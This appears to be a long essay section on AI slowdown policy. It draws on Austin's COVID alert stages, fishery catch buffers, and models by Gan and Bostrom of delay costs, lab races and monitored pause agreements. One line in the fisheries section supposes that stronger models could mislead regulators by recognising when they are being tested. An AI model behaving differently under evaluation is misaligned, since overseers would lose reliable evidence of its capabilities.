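Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, tested whether milder restrictions could reduce the need for lockdowns in Austin. Their system has four stages: blue, yellow, orange and red. In a population without immunity, each infected person would infect an average of 1.87 others in yellow, 1.45 in orange and 1.02 in red, the lockdown stage. The city moves to yellow at 10 hospital admissions a day, to orange at 20 and to red at 120. The researchers chose these triggers to minimize the cost of restrictions while keeping at least a 95 percent chance that Austin's 331 intensive-care beds would be enough.

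They compared this system with simpler rules in 300 simulations of the following year.

| Rule | When the red stage starts | Median days in red | Chance of running out of intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages (yellow and red) | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Rule proposed by Harvard researchers | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |
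| Rule based on France's system | COVID patients fill 60% of intensive-care beds | 39 | 38% |

Under the four-stage system, the lockdown could start at 120 admissions a day instead of 90 because the orange stage had already slowed the epidemic, so fewer new infections built up before the lockdown took effect. This supports the earlier argument that an AI slowdown already in force makes a later pause safer.

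How much better four stages are than two depends on how people weigh the restrictions. In the model, a red day counts as ten times the burden of an orange one, so the 51 red days that the four-stage system avoids equal about 510 orange days, more than the whole simulated year. If a red day were only twice the burden, they would equal roughly 100 orange days, and a city could easily spend longer than that in orange. Anyone comparing a long AI slowdown with a short pause has to make a similar judgment.

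The French rule led to more days of lockdown and a much higher chance of running out of beds than the four-stage system did. It started a lockdown while 40 percent of the beds were still free, but bed occupancy is a late signal. By the time COVID patients fill 60 percent of the beds, many of the people who will need the rest have already caught the virus. The size of a margin is therefore a poor measure of safety unless one also knows how quickly the indicator responds.

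### What happened when Austin used the system

Austin adopted its staged alerts in May 2020. In October the hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity for COVID patients from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and were short of staff. The researchers recalculated the triggers and found that the orange and red stages should start sooner. City leaders worried that changing the rules would damage public trust, so they didn't announce the new triggers until admissions had begun to rise.

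The red stage began on 23 December. The number of intensive-care patients peaked 20 days later, just below the limit of 200. With triggers designed for 331 beds, the city would have acted later and probably run out of beds. The red stage lasted 48 days, much longer than the 14-day median in the simulations, which had assumed 331 beds.

Yang and colleagues, who include designers of the system and city officials, report that by March 2021 the county around Austin had recorded 73 COVID deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 across Texas. The Austin area also spent fewer days under the state's winter restrictions on businesses and non-urgent surgery than any of the other 21 hospital regions. These comparisons are encouraging, but we can't tell from them how much the alerts contributed, because places differ in age, wealth and behaviour.

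### How far Austin's experience applies to AI

Austin's experience supports choosing an indicator that gives early warning. An AI company that waits for a serious incident before slowing down is like a city that waits for its hospitals to fill. The share of AI research that models do themselves might give an earlier signal, although nobody has shown how well it predicts the threshold.

The limit can also move. Austin's estimated intensive-care capacity fell by 40 percent within months. The AI threshold could fall too, for instance if a safety method stopped working on newer models, so a regulator would have to keep rechecking its estimate of the threshold as well as testing the models.

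But Austin had far better information than an AI regulator would. Its hospitals knew how many beds they had, and the city had seven months of local data on how much different restrictions slowed the virus. *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* describes how the city's task force forecast hospital needs three weeks ahead, and how researchers later checked those forecasts against what happened. An AI regulator has no comparable record of thresholds crossed or narrowly avoided.

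An overshoot in Austin would also have been temporary. If the city had run out of hospital beds for a week, people who might otherwise have lived would have died, but the shortage would have ended as patients recovered and the lockdown reduced new infections. Crossing the AI threshold may be much harder to undo.

### Setting the catch below the overfishing limit

Fisheries scientists have assessed the same fish populations, or *stocks*, many times. A US law passed in 2006 requires annual catch limits that prevent overfishing. For each stock, scientists estimate an *overfishing limit*, the catch from fishing at the highest rate the stock can sustain long term. The estimate may be too high, so managers set the permitted catch somewhat lower.

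Shertzer, Prager and Williams (2008), in *A probability-based approach to setting annual catch levels*, proposed that managers first decide what chance of overfishing they will accept each year, and then calculate the catch that matches it. Ralston, Punt and colleagues (2011), in *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments*, describe a simple version used on the US west coast:

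permitted catch = estimated limit × e^(zσ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error on a logarithmic scale. A σ of 0.36 means the true limit has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 70 and 143 percent of the estimate. The accepted chance determines z, the point on a standard bell curve with that much probability below it. For an accepted chance of 45 percent, z is −0.126, so the permitted catch is e^(−0.126 × 0.36), or 95.6 percent of the estimated limit, which leaves a buffer of 4.4 percent. For 40 percent, z is −0.253 and the buffer is about 9 percent.

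The buffers are small because the managers accept almost even odds of overfishing in any one year. If the errors in different years are independent, a 45 percent chance each year means a 95 percent chance of overfishing at least once in five years. Even a 10 percent chance each year means a 41 percent chance over the same period. This is tolerable when a stock can recover from a bad year, but much less so when a single overshoot might be irreversible. The rule also ignores how bad the overfishing would be. *The effects of life history strategy and uncertainty on a probability-based approach* warns that the accepted chance alone doesn't describe all the risks of a catch rule.

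Shertzer and colleagues tested their method in 10,000 simulations of gag, a grouper caught off the southeastern United States. The chance of overfishing was at least 50 percent a year before the rule took effect, then fell to the level managers had chosen. Accepting less risk meant smaller catches at first, but the fish left in the sea bred, so the stock grew faster and the difference in catches shrank over the following years. A cautious fishery thus gets back part of the catch it gives up, while an AI pause has no such automatic return.

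### When scientists underestimated their own errors

The figure of 0.36 comes from comparing 81 assessments of 17 west-coast stocks. Fifteen assessments of Pacific whiting, one of the best-studied stocks, gave estimates of the mass of spawning fish in 1985 that ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes. The statistical error calculated within a single assessment averaged about 18 percent, but the variation between assessments was about twice as large. Ralston and colleagues called their figure a lower bound because it left out errors in forecasting the stock and in estimating the sustainable rate of fishing.

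Later work supported that warning. *Estimating among-assessment variation in overfishing limits* (Privitera-Johnson and Punt, 2019) compared forecasts of the overfishing limit, instead of estimates of past fish numbers, and found a σ of about 0.49 to 0.53. In March 2019 the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* recommended raising σ from 0.36 to 0.50 for the best-studied stocks, and adding 7.5 percent of that value for each further year without a new full assessment. If scientists have overestimated a stock, catches based on their estimate deplete it further, so the error tends to grow. With an accepted 45 percent chance of overfishing, the buffer rose from 4.4 to 6.1 percent, and reaches 10 percent in the tenth year.

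The old σ made little difference to the risk at these accepted chances, but it would make much more difference for a cautious manager who accepted only smaller ones. The table applies the same formula to those smaller chances.

| Accepted chance of exceeding the limit | Buffer if σ is 0.36 | Buffer if σ is 0.50 | Actual chance if managers use 0.36 but σ is really 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 4.4% | 6.1% | 46% |
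| 40% | 8.7% | 11.9% | 43% |
| 5% | 45% | 56% | 12% |
| 1% | 57% | 69% | 5% |

A manager who wants a 1 percent chance of overshoot ends up with a chance of almost 5 percent. An AI regulator would presumably want a small chance too, so it would be much more exposed to this kind of mistake than the west-coast managers were.

### Overfishing when boats caught less than the limit

In New England, errors in estimates of fish numbers had much worse effects. Managers of cod, haddock and other bottom-living fish generally aimed to keep fishing at or below 75 percent of the rate that counts as overfishing. Wiedenmann and Jensen (2018), in *Uncertainty in stock assessment estimates for New England groundfish and its impact*, studied 15 stocks from 2004 to 2014. On average, boats caught 29 percent less than the target catch, yet the rate of fishing was 151 percent above its target. There were far fewer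 fish than scientists had estimated, so even the smaller catch took too large a share.

By a rough calculation, the margin was much too small. If boats had caught the full catch target and the fishing rate had risen in proportion, the rate would have been about 3.5 times the target rate (2.51 ÷ 0.71). A 25 percent margin makes up for an error of only about 1.3 times. The 3.5 ratio is only indicative, because it is based on averages across stocks that vary a lot.

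The main cause was repeated overestimation of the number of fish, often in several assessments in a row. Many stocks also gained fewer young fish than expected. The researchers don't know why either problem occurred. Of the 14 stocks that managers were trying to rebuild, nine had not recovered. The fishery also lost catch and revenue that healthier stocks would have provided, so in this case too small a margin hurt the people it was meant to protect from losses.

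Wiedenmann and Jensen also recall the collapse of Canada's northern cod in the early 1990s. As the stock declined, boats caught more fish for the same effort, and scientists who relied on those catches overestimated its size. Stronger models could similarly mislead an AI regulator if they were better at recognising tests.

New England may be unusual. The Lenfest Ocean Program's *Buffers for Scientific Uncertainty in Stock Assessments*, which summarises a 2022 comparison of repeated assessments, reports that estimates varied by region but showed little sign of a consistent bias. A buffer based on random error might therefore work reasonably well in many places. But it would fail where every assessment has the same error, and managers may not learn which situation they are in until years later.

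### Rules that cut fishing by degrees

In *Could recent overfishing of New England groundfish have been prevented*, Wiedenmann and Jensen (2019) used the original assessments of nine troubled fish stocks to calculate the catches that 378 combinations of rules would have allowed. Some of the rules cut the fishing rate gradually as a stock fell below its target size. The strictest of these stopped all fishing when the stock was below a tenth of its target.

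A gradual rule has a weakness here because it relies on the same estimates that were too high. If scientists wrongly believe a stock is healthy, the rule doesn't reduce fishing. The rule worked much better when combined with a correction for past errors. For example, if earlier assessments had overestimated a stock by 50 percent, managers could divide the new estimate by 1.5 before applying the rule.

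Permitted catches fell most when they were kept fixed until the next assessment instead of being adjusted to forecasts. Managers had often allowed larger catches because they expected a stock to grow, and then it didn't. Fixed catches avoided this mistake. For most stocks, neither fixed catches nor the correction for past errors was enough alone, but combining them with each other or with a gradual rule made overfishing much less frequent and much less severe.

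The study also tested limits on how quickly the permitted catch could change, which would make planning easier for fishing businesses. These limits often led to higher catches than the original rules. If the catch turns out to need halving, but managers can cut it by only 20 percent a year, the reduction takes more than three years. A gradual AI slowdown would have the same problem if its rules prevented a regulator from tightening the limit quickly after bad news.

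### How far the fisheries evidence applies to AI

An AI regulator could make the same correction for past errors. If users repeatedly discovered abilities that testers had missed, the regulator could raise each new test result by the amount that earlier tests had usually fallen short. It could also widen the safety margin automatically as the latest full assessment got older, which would give companies a reason to test again. If it expected progress in safety research, it could wait until tests confirmed that progress before relaxing a limit.

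The regulator could also estimate its uncertainty by comparing where different teams, or the same team in different years, had placed the threshold. As with fish stocks, the spread of these estimates would be only a lower bound on the error, because they might all rest on the same false assumption.

The small model of AI margins used an invented uncertainty of two doublings, or about 1.39 on the logarithmic scale, close to the 1.44 that west-coast managers used before 2019 for fish stocks with very little data. If an AI regulator accepted a 45 percent chance of overshoot, as those managers did, its margin would be only about a quarter of a doubling, or one month of progress, plus the progress made while development was stopping. At a 5 percent chance, it would be about 3.3 doublings, or 13 months. An AI regulator can use the fisheries formula but should not copy the accepted chance of overshoot,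 which reflects how well a fish stock recovers.

Recovery also made it possible to improve the fisheries rules. By 2014, Georges Bank haddock and Acadian redfish had rebuilt while several cod and flounder stocks had not, so scientists could compare what had happened to each. They still had to judge past mistakes against newer estimates that could also be wrong, because nobody counts all the fish. AI developers may face only one threshold of this kind. If crossing it is irreversible, they will not be able to learn from repeated failures how large the margin should have been.

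## What does the delay cost in lost progress?

Austin's leaders could count the extra days of lockdown that a lower trigger would bring. The losses from delaying AI are harder to add up, partly because they are of four kinds. Benefits arrive later, so if AI finds a new drug in 2031 instead of 2030, patients go without it for another year. Customers lose services when a lab moves chips to safety research. People also stay exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could have reduced. And the leading developer gives up some of its lead, which matters if its rivals keep going.

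Gan estimates the cost of lost services, and Bostrom that of lives that end before the benefits arrive. Neither estimates the third cost, although Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose the world faces a 0.1 percent chance each year of a catastrophic pandemic, and better AI would halve it. A year's delay would then add 0.05 percentage points of risk. That is tiny compared with the AI risk in Gan's scenario, but it would matter to someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is well below 1 percent.

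### Services lost to customers

In Gan's model, the value of a month's services is the square root of their quality times the compute that serves customers. Quality rises tenfold between automated software engineering and AI that beats top experts, so the same chips provide about 3.2 times as much value at the end. Gan adds up the monthly values, discounting later ones by 3 percent a year, and compares the total with the total under full-speed development.

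The table shows three plans that delay development by up to a year. In each, the lab first puts all its chips into safety research, then follows its original path while using some of its spare compute for safety. The second column shows how productive safety research must be for the plan to keep the monthly hazard below Gan's main ceiling. A value of 1 is the productivity fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments.

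| Plan | Productivity needed | Loss over five years | Loss over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare compute for safety | 0.69 | 13% | 100% |
| 12 months of safety research, then the usual 5% for safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 51% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% for safety | 1.00 | 4.1% | 52% |

The first plan is the strictest, and customers get nothing for 30 months. It loses only 13 percent of five-year value because the later months are worth much more. Compute doubles every six months, so after five years it is 1,024 times as large, and a month of services is worth about 100 times as much as at the start, before discounting. If compute stopped growing at month 30, the loss would be about 29 percent under Gan's equations. A company that has to pay its staff and creditors in the meantime would also care more about the two-year figure.

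These losses leave out the chance that full-speed development ends in a catastrophe that stops all services. A rough calculation can include it. Suppose the catastrophe would come at the end of the run, and an immediate one-year pause removes the same share of the hazard as in the main scenario. The pause then increases expected services over five years only if the risk of catastrophe at full speed is above about 4 percent.

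### Why better evidence lowers the price

A regulator that promises to keep the hazard below a ceiling has to plan for the lowest productivity it can't rule out. To meet the ceiling, the lab in Gan's scenario must cut the final model's hazard by a factor of about 115. At the fitted productivity, this takes the knowledge that 55 months of safety research would produce at the usual rate.

The plan that loses the least progress reaches about 55 months' worth of safety research and stops customer services for only 7.5 months. During those months, the lab uses all its chips for safety research and completes about 20 months' worth. During the 18 months of development that follow, it uses 40 percent of its compute for safety and completes the other 35 months' worth at 1.9 times the usual rate. Customers get 39 percent of the compute in that period, not far below their usual 45 percent.

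If the regulator can rule out only productivity below 0.69, the lab must do as much research as it would in 80 months at its usual rate. It can do 33 months' worth by using every chip for research for a full year. It must do the other 47 during the 18 months of development, at 2.6 times the usual rate. That takes all the compute that development doesn't need and leaves none for customers.

Safety research might be equally productive in both cases. Better evidence reduces the loss because the lab no longer has to prepare for a possibility that the regulator can now exclude. The difference between losing 13 percent and 4.1 percent of five-year services is therefore due to uncertainty, and a study that narrowed it would be valuable even if it produced no new safety technique. The plan with the smaller loss also has a smaller safety margin. If productivity equals the fitted value, that plan leaves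 an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 2 percent under the strict plan.

### Lives that end during the delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argues that a successful superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares launching it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. The patient may die while waiting for a better surgeon, though waiting may still be wise.

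His simplest calculation assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. An immediate launch that kills everyone with probability x therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 percent. Bostrom doesn't recommend taking such a risk. The calculation allows only an immediate launch or none at all, and most of his paper is about how long to wait while researchers make the system safer.

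As in his other models, the developer should launch once the risk has fallen far enough. If the yearly death rate is m₀ before launch and m₁ after a successful one, and r is again the rate of safety progress, that level is

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Suppose a system has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. The death rates are 1/40 and 1/1,400, and r is 0.105, the continuous equivalent of a 10 percent yearly reduction. The developer should launch when the risk reaches 0.0243 ÷ 0.1304, or about 19 percent, which takes 9.4 years.

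Most of the best delays in Bostrom's tables are shorter than ten years, and many are zero. If the starting risk is 5 percent and research removes 10 percent of it a year, the developer should launch at once, because more lives would be lost than saved by waiting a year. If the starting risk is 50 percent and research halves it every year, the best delay is 3.9 years, because research soon removes most of the risk. If research removes only 1 percent of that risk a year, waiting achieves so little that an immediate launch is again best. The long delays come when the risk is very high and progress is slow, such as 35.5 years when the risk starts at 99 percent and research removes 1 percent of it a year.

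These delays are short compared with a lifetime but long compared with any pause companies or governments have tried. By the same accounting, a one-year pause loses only about 5.5 percent of the value of a successful launch, at a 3 percent discount rate. If it removed as much of the hazard as Gan's immediate pause does, it would be worthwhile whenever the risk without it was above about 6 percent.

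### How discounting and risk aversion change the best delay

Bostrom adds three considerations, one at a time, to the case with a 50 percent starting risk and 10 percent yearly progress. In the table, the first three risks at launch follow from his formulas, and he states the last one directly.

| Assumptions | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
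| Later years are discounted at 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| People are also averse to risk | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting lengthens the delay at first because it reduces the value of the extra life a successful launch would bring. Without discounting, 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40 years. At a 3 percent discount rate, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years of life today and the 40 years about 18, so a successful launch less than doubles the value of people's remaining lives. They should therefore be less willing to risk their present lives on it.

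If life after launch is much better, however, discounting shortens the best delay, because an impatient person wants the improvement soon. When life becomes twice as good, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years with it.

Risk aversion lengthens the best delay because people value extra years less when they already expect many. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from health economists' studies of how people value longer lives. With the strongest effect he considers, the best delay rises from 8.4 years to 9.0.

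The best delay also depends on how long a person expects to live without AI. In the first row of the table, it is about four months for someone with ten years left and almost 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom concludes that a policy giving extra weight to the worst-off should have a shorter delay, since old, ill and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. A parent or grandparent might still prefer to wait for the sake of the young, but he thinks this roughly cancels out because young people also care about their older relatives.

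### Objections to the life-expectancy figures

The figure of 1,400 years depends on AI ending ageing, which nobody has shown it can do. If a successful launch raised remaining life from 40 years to only 60, launching immediately would be better than never launching only if the risk were below 33 percent. In the example with a 50 percent starting risk, the best delay would rise from 9.4 years to almost 20.

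Bostrom also overstates the death rate over the next few years. He assumes a constant rate of 2.5 percent a year, which gives people an average of 40 more years. The current rate is only about 0.76 percent (62 million deaths a year in a world population of roughly 8.2 billion), because most people's risk is low now and rises as they age. With the lower rate, his formula gives a best delay of about 20 years. That is probably too long, since the death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged during the delay, but it suggests that 9.4 years is too short.

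Medicine may also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would change his results. He says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most of them would still expect to be alive. In one of his scenarios with several phases of safety research, the best pause after AGI appears is 1.3 years. If deaths fell to the rate of healthy 20-year-olds at that point, the best pause would be 6.3 years with a 3 percent discount rate, or 14.9 years with a 1.5 percent rate.

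He doesn't estimate how likely such a medical breakthrough is. In his main tables, he assumes there won't be one, so for anyone who expects one within a few decades, the tables overstate the loss from waiting. Narrower AI systems could still be used for medical research during a pause in frontier development, and might even help bring about such a breakthrough.

Deaths could also rise if AI systems just short of AGI made the world more dangerous. In the same scenario with a 20 percent starting risk, doubling the death rate shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

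### Counting people who don't yet exist

The calculation's most important omission is future generations. One critic in an online discussion of Bostrom's paper pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Had they done so, humanity might have died out long ago. Another wrote that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that the calculation leaves out both wishes. A defender answered that most people do care mainly about those already alive, and cited falling birth rates as evidence.

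Bostrom took future people into account in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003). By his own summary, it showed that even very long delays can in theory be best for humanity as a whole if they make extinction less likely.

If humanity's future is long, a small reduction in extinction risk can justify a long delay. Suppose humanity would last a million years after a successful launch, and each year is equally valuable. A ten-year delay then loses one part in 100,000 of that future. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 1 percent of it, which is worth a delay of 10,000 years. People who die during the delay still matter, but they are far fewer than the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

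On this view, the main limit on the delay is the chance that something else destroys civilisation first. Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) models the delay this way, and according to Bostrom, Binder found that the best time to launch is when safety is improving, in proportional terms, only as fast as the background danger accumulates. Suppose other causes have a 0.1 percent chance of wiping out humanity each year (an invented figure), and that the AI risk again starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The developer should then wait about 38 years, until the risk is just under 1 percent, instead of launching after 9.4 years, when it is still 19 percent.

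Such a long wait helps only if researchers keep making progress. If they stopped learning after five years, the other 33 would only add danger. Someone who counts future people also has more reason to fear that a pause will become permanent, because all later generations would lose any benefits AI could have brought. If a 38-year moratorium had a one-in-five chance of never ending, that risk could cancel most of the gain in safety, depending on how good the future would be without advanced AI.

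Counting everyone equally doesn't always favour caution either. Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) studies a planner who weighs faster economic growth against a constant yearly risk of extinction. In Bostrom's summary, the planner accepts much more total risk if AI also reduces deaths from other causes, and the result depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer.

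### Losing the year early, late or by degrees

A government that accepts a one-year delay can still choose when the delay affects customers. The table applies Gan's service formula to three ways of delaying the final model by 12 months. The early trigger starts a pause as soon as AI automates software engineering, and the late trigger starts it 15 months later. In both pauses, the lab moves its research chips to safety, then follows its original path with less compute and gives the spare chips to customers. The third option, a slowdown, uses the compute floors from Gan's comparison of rules.

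| Rule | First year | Second year | Months 25 to 30 | All five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early trigger, then a pause | 14% loss | 40% loss | 17% loss | 3.6% loss |
| Gradual slowdown | 10% gain | 40% loss | 20% loss | 3.4% loss |
| Single late pause | none | 35% loss | 22% loss | 3.4% loss |

The slowdown improves services in the first year because customers get about two-thirds of the compute instead of 45 percent, and models would not have advanced much by then anyway. That makes a slowdown easier to introduce, although the loss in the second year is as large as under the early pause. Under the late pause, customers lose nothing for the first 15 months, but the pause then holds back improvements just as they would have become most valuable.

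Over five years, customers lose almost the same amount of services under all three rules, because each keeps the best model from them for 12 months. The late pause saves 0.2 percent of five-year services, which is a poor reason to wait. In the same scenario, it leaves a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with about 15 percent under the other two rules.

Once a rule is in force, some losses are certain. Customers get better models later wherever the threshold turns out to be, and chips used for safety can't serve them. Other losses are uncertain. The delay leads to deaths only if the delayed models would have saved lives, and it shrinks a lead only if rivals don't slow down too.

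How much safe progress a safety margin loses depends on where the threshold actually is. At the pace in the earlier model of margins, stopping four doublings below the estimated threshold loses 16 months of safe progress if the estimate is right. If the threshold is a year of progress beyond the estimate, the loss is 28 months. If the threshold is just above the stopping point, almost no safe progress is lost.

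The rules also differ in how much delay they add if the threshold is a year of progress farther away than expected. A slowdown that halves the pace until AI reaches the threshold adds another 12 months. A fixed 12-month pause adds no further delay, but it comes too early to provide time in the critical window. If the government still wants that time, it has to order a second pause and lose a second year. An open-ended stop can lose the most progress, because it lasts until someone produces enough evidence to lift it.

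## Can a gradual slowdown survive competition?

A developer that keeps a safety margin gives up part of its lead as well as some progress. In the earlier model of margins, with a threshold uncertain by two doublings and an overshoot as bad as losing 100 months of progress, the best margin was 17 months, which left a 3.7 percent chance of overshoot. A developer whose rival would catch up in 12 months can't keep that margin on its own without losing its lead. If it uses all 12 months for the margin, the chance of overshoot is 13 percent, and if it keeps six in reserve, the chance is 35 percent. If it has only three months to use, the margin covers only the time it takes to stop, and the chance is 50 percent.

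These figures include only the leader's overshoot. Once the rival catches up, it can cross the threshold itself, so if only one developer keeps a safety margin, that margin may delay the crossing but not prevent it.

### Why one lab's restraint achieves little

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the single-developer model to three labs competing for a commercial prize. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. When the labs race, they put 50 percent of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, as in the earlier full-speed scenario. A common rule that served their joint interest would cut that share to 0.06 percent and lengthen development to 69 months, reducing the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent.

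Labs acting together would accept another month of delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A racing lab would require a reduction of about 0.083, 33 times as much. It ignores the two thirds of the harm that would fall on its rivals, which triples the requirement to 0.0075. The remaining 0.075 makes up for its lower chance of winning the prize.

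Gan assumed the 50 percent share and chose the value of a head start that would make labs pick it. At that value, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The gap also shrinks if AI is less dangerous. With a 25 percent risk at full speed, a racing lab demands about seven times as much as the group would.

If one lab alone adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That drop is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds all three labs. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, calls for internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to leave the race as fast as before. In the model, if every lab raised its safety share of compute from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would also raise their research share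 to 75 percent, and the risk would still be about 54 percent.

A government could impose a common rule on its own labs, but foreign rivals limit how strict the rule can be. At a research share of 0.06 percent, a foreign follower would overtake all three labs after about 14 months.

### How quickly a rival catches up

That estimate comes from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying what the leader has learned. Copying slows as the gap closes, because less remains to copy.

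For example, suppose the leader halts when it is six units ahead. The follower is gaining one unit a month, 0.8 from copying and 0.2 from its own research. At that pace it would catch up in six months. But when it has covered half the distance, copying brings only 0.4 units a month, and near the end almost all its progress comes from its own research. The time it needs is

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap, δ is the share of the gap that the follower copies each month, and a is the progress from its own research. Here δ is 0.8 ÷ 6, or 0.133, and the answer is about 12 months.

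Both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan worked backwards from them and found that copying must account for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share. If it is roughly right, better security would give a leader noticeably more time. Halving the rate of copying would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as tighter chip controls might, would lengthen it to 13.5 months.

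A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead much longer if it moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. In Gan's scenario, the leader needs to devote only about 0.85 percent of its compute to capability research to do this. A leader that stops completely loses its lead after 12 months, so this is a strong competitive argument for a gradual slowdown. But the lead still shrinks, and at 0.85 percent the follower draws level in month 47, just as the leader finishes, which leaves no time for another pause.

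### Rules that protect the leader and endanger everyone

The next table shows the chance of a catastrophe in either country when the leader adopts a rule alone and the follower keeps racing. Gan assumes the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. The danger ends when either country reaches the top of the capability range.

| Rule adopted by the leader | Worldwide risk | Part from the leader | Part from the follower | Shortest catch-up time during the run |
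|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full-speed race) | 80% | 67 points | 13 points | 9.9 months |
| 12-month pause, with research chips moved to safety | 29% | 19 points | 10 points | 0 months |
| Compute floors, with 5% for research | 41% | 11 points | 31 points | 4.5 months |
| Safety floor, with chips taken from customers | 57% | 41 points | 16 points | 9.9 months |
| Minimum age for research models | 87% | 51 points | 36 points | 3.9 months |
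| Monthly ceiling on hazard | 97% | 49 points | 47 points | 1.5 months |

In the single-developer model, the ceiling and the minimum age lower the risk by 10 and 7 points. When the follower is included, both rules raise the worldwide risk, because most of their delay comes late. At full speed, the leader finishes before the follower gets far into the most dangerous range. Under a late restriction, the leader spends extra months near the top of that range while the follower, which knows less about safety, catches up. Both countries then have very dangerous models at the same time.

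Compute floors add more of their delay early, while the follower is still weak. They also give the follower more time, and the follower's part of the risk rises from 13 to 31 points. But the leader does so much more safety research that the total risk still falls by half.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country finishes, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to protect everyone. If the follower's models stay dangerous until it finishes too, the risk is 99 percent in a race, 94 percent with the leader's pause and 86 percent with the compute floors. In that case, sharing safety research helps a great deal only if a rule also slows the leader. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would still be 94 percent in a race, but it would fall to 47 percent with the pause.

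### Why agreements weaken with time

When both countries pause, neither loses ground to the other, so the pause can last longer than 12 months. In Gan's scenario, a mutual pause with continued safety research leaves a risk of 27 percent if it lasts one year, about 7 percent if it lasts two and about 2 percent if it lasts three. These figures again assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes.

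Each country would still gain by secretly carrying on. In Gan's example, which uses invented payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if they race and 3.2 if it secretly breaks out and succeeds. If the other country discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its programme and both race again. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without catching every violation, but at that level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

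Discovering a secret programme helps only if it happens before the follower overtakes the leader. The chip supply keeps growing during a pause, so a programme that starts later has more compute and closes the same gap sooner, which leaves less time to discover it. The two countries then have to monitor more intensively to have the same chance of catching it in time. Neither will give up more than 1.5 for monitoring, because that is all it gains from avoiding a race.

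| Months into the pause | Time a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to deter it | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | no |

Cooperation holds until month 18.9, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify this, cooperation becomes safer and more valuable and holds until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until at least month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned three-year pause remains for a secret programme to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. If a country needs two months to respond by restarting its programme, cooperation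 lasts only until month 10.9.

The exact dates mean little, because they depend on invented payoffs and costs. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to cheating. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. With a 25 percent risk at full speed, cooperation ends almost immediately unless monitoring is cheaper.

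Gan's finding that response times shrink is more robust, because it appears in every variation where countries have any time to respond at the start. Closely matched countries start with less time. A follower six months behind, but with as much compute as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months even without copying. Cooperation requires 6.9 months in the example, so the two countries could not start an agreement unless monitoring became cheaper.

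The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would have to last well beyond all of these dates. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the plan, say the slowdown would still feel faster than any period in human history. To sustain the five-year pause at the end, the two countries would need much cheaper monitoring or slower growth in compute.

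### Long, mild slowdowns compared with short, full pauses

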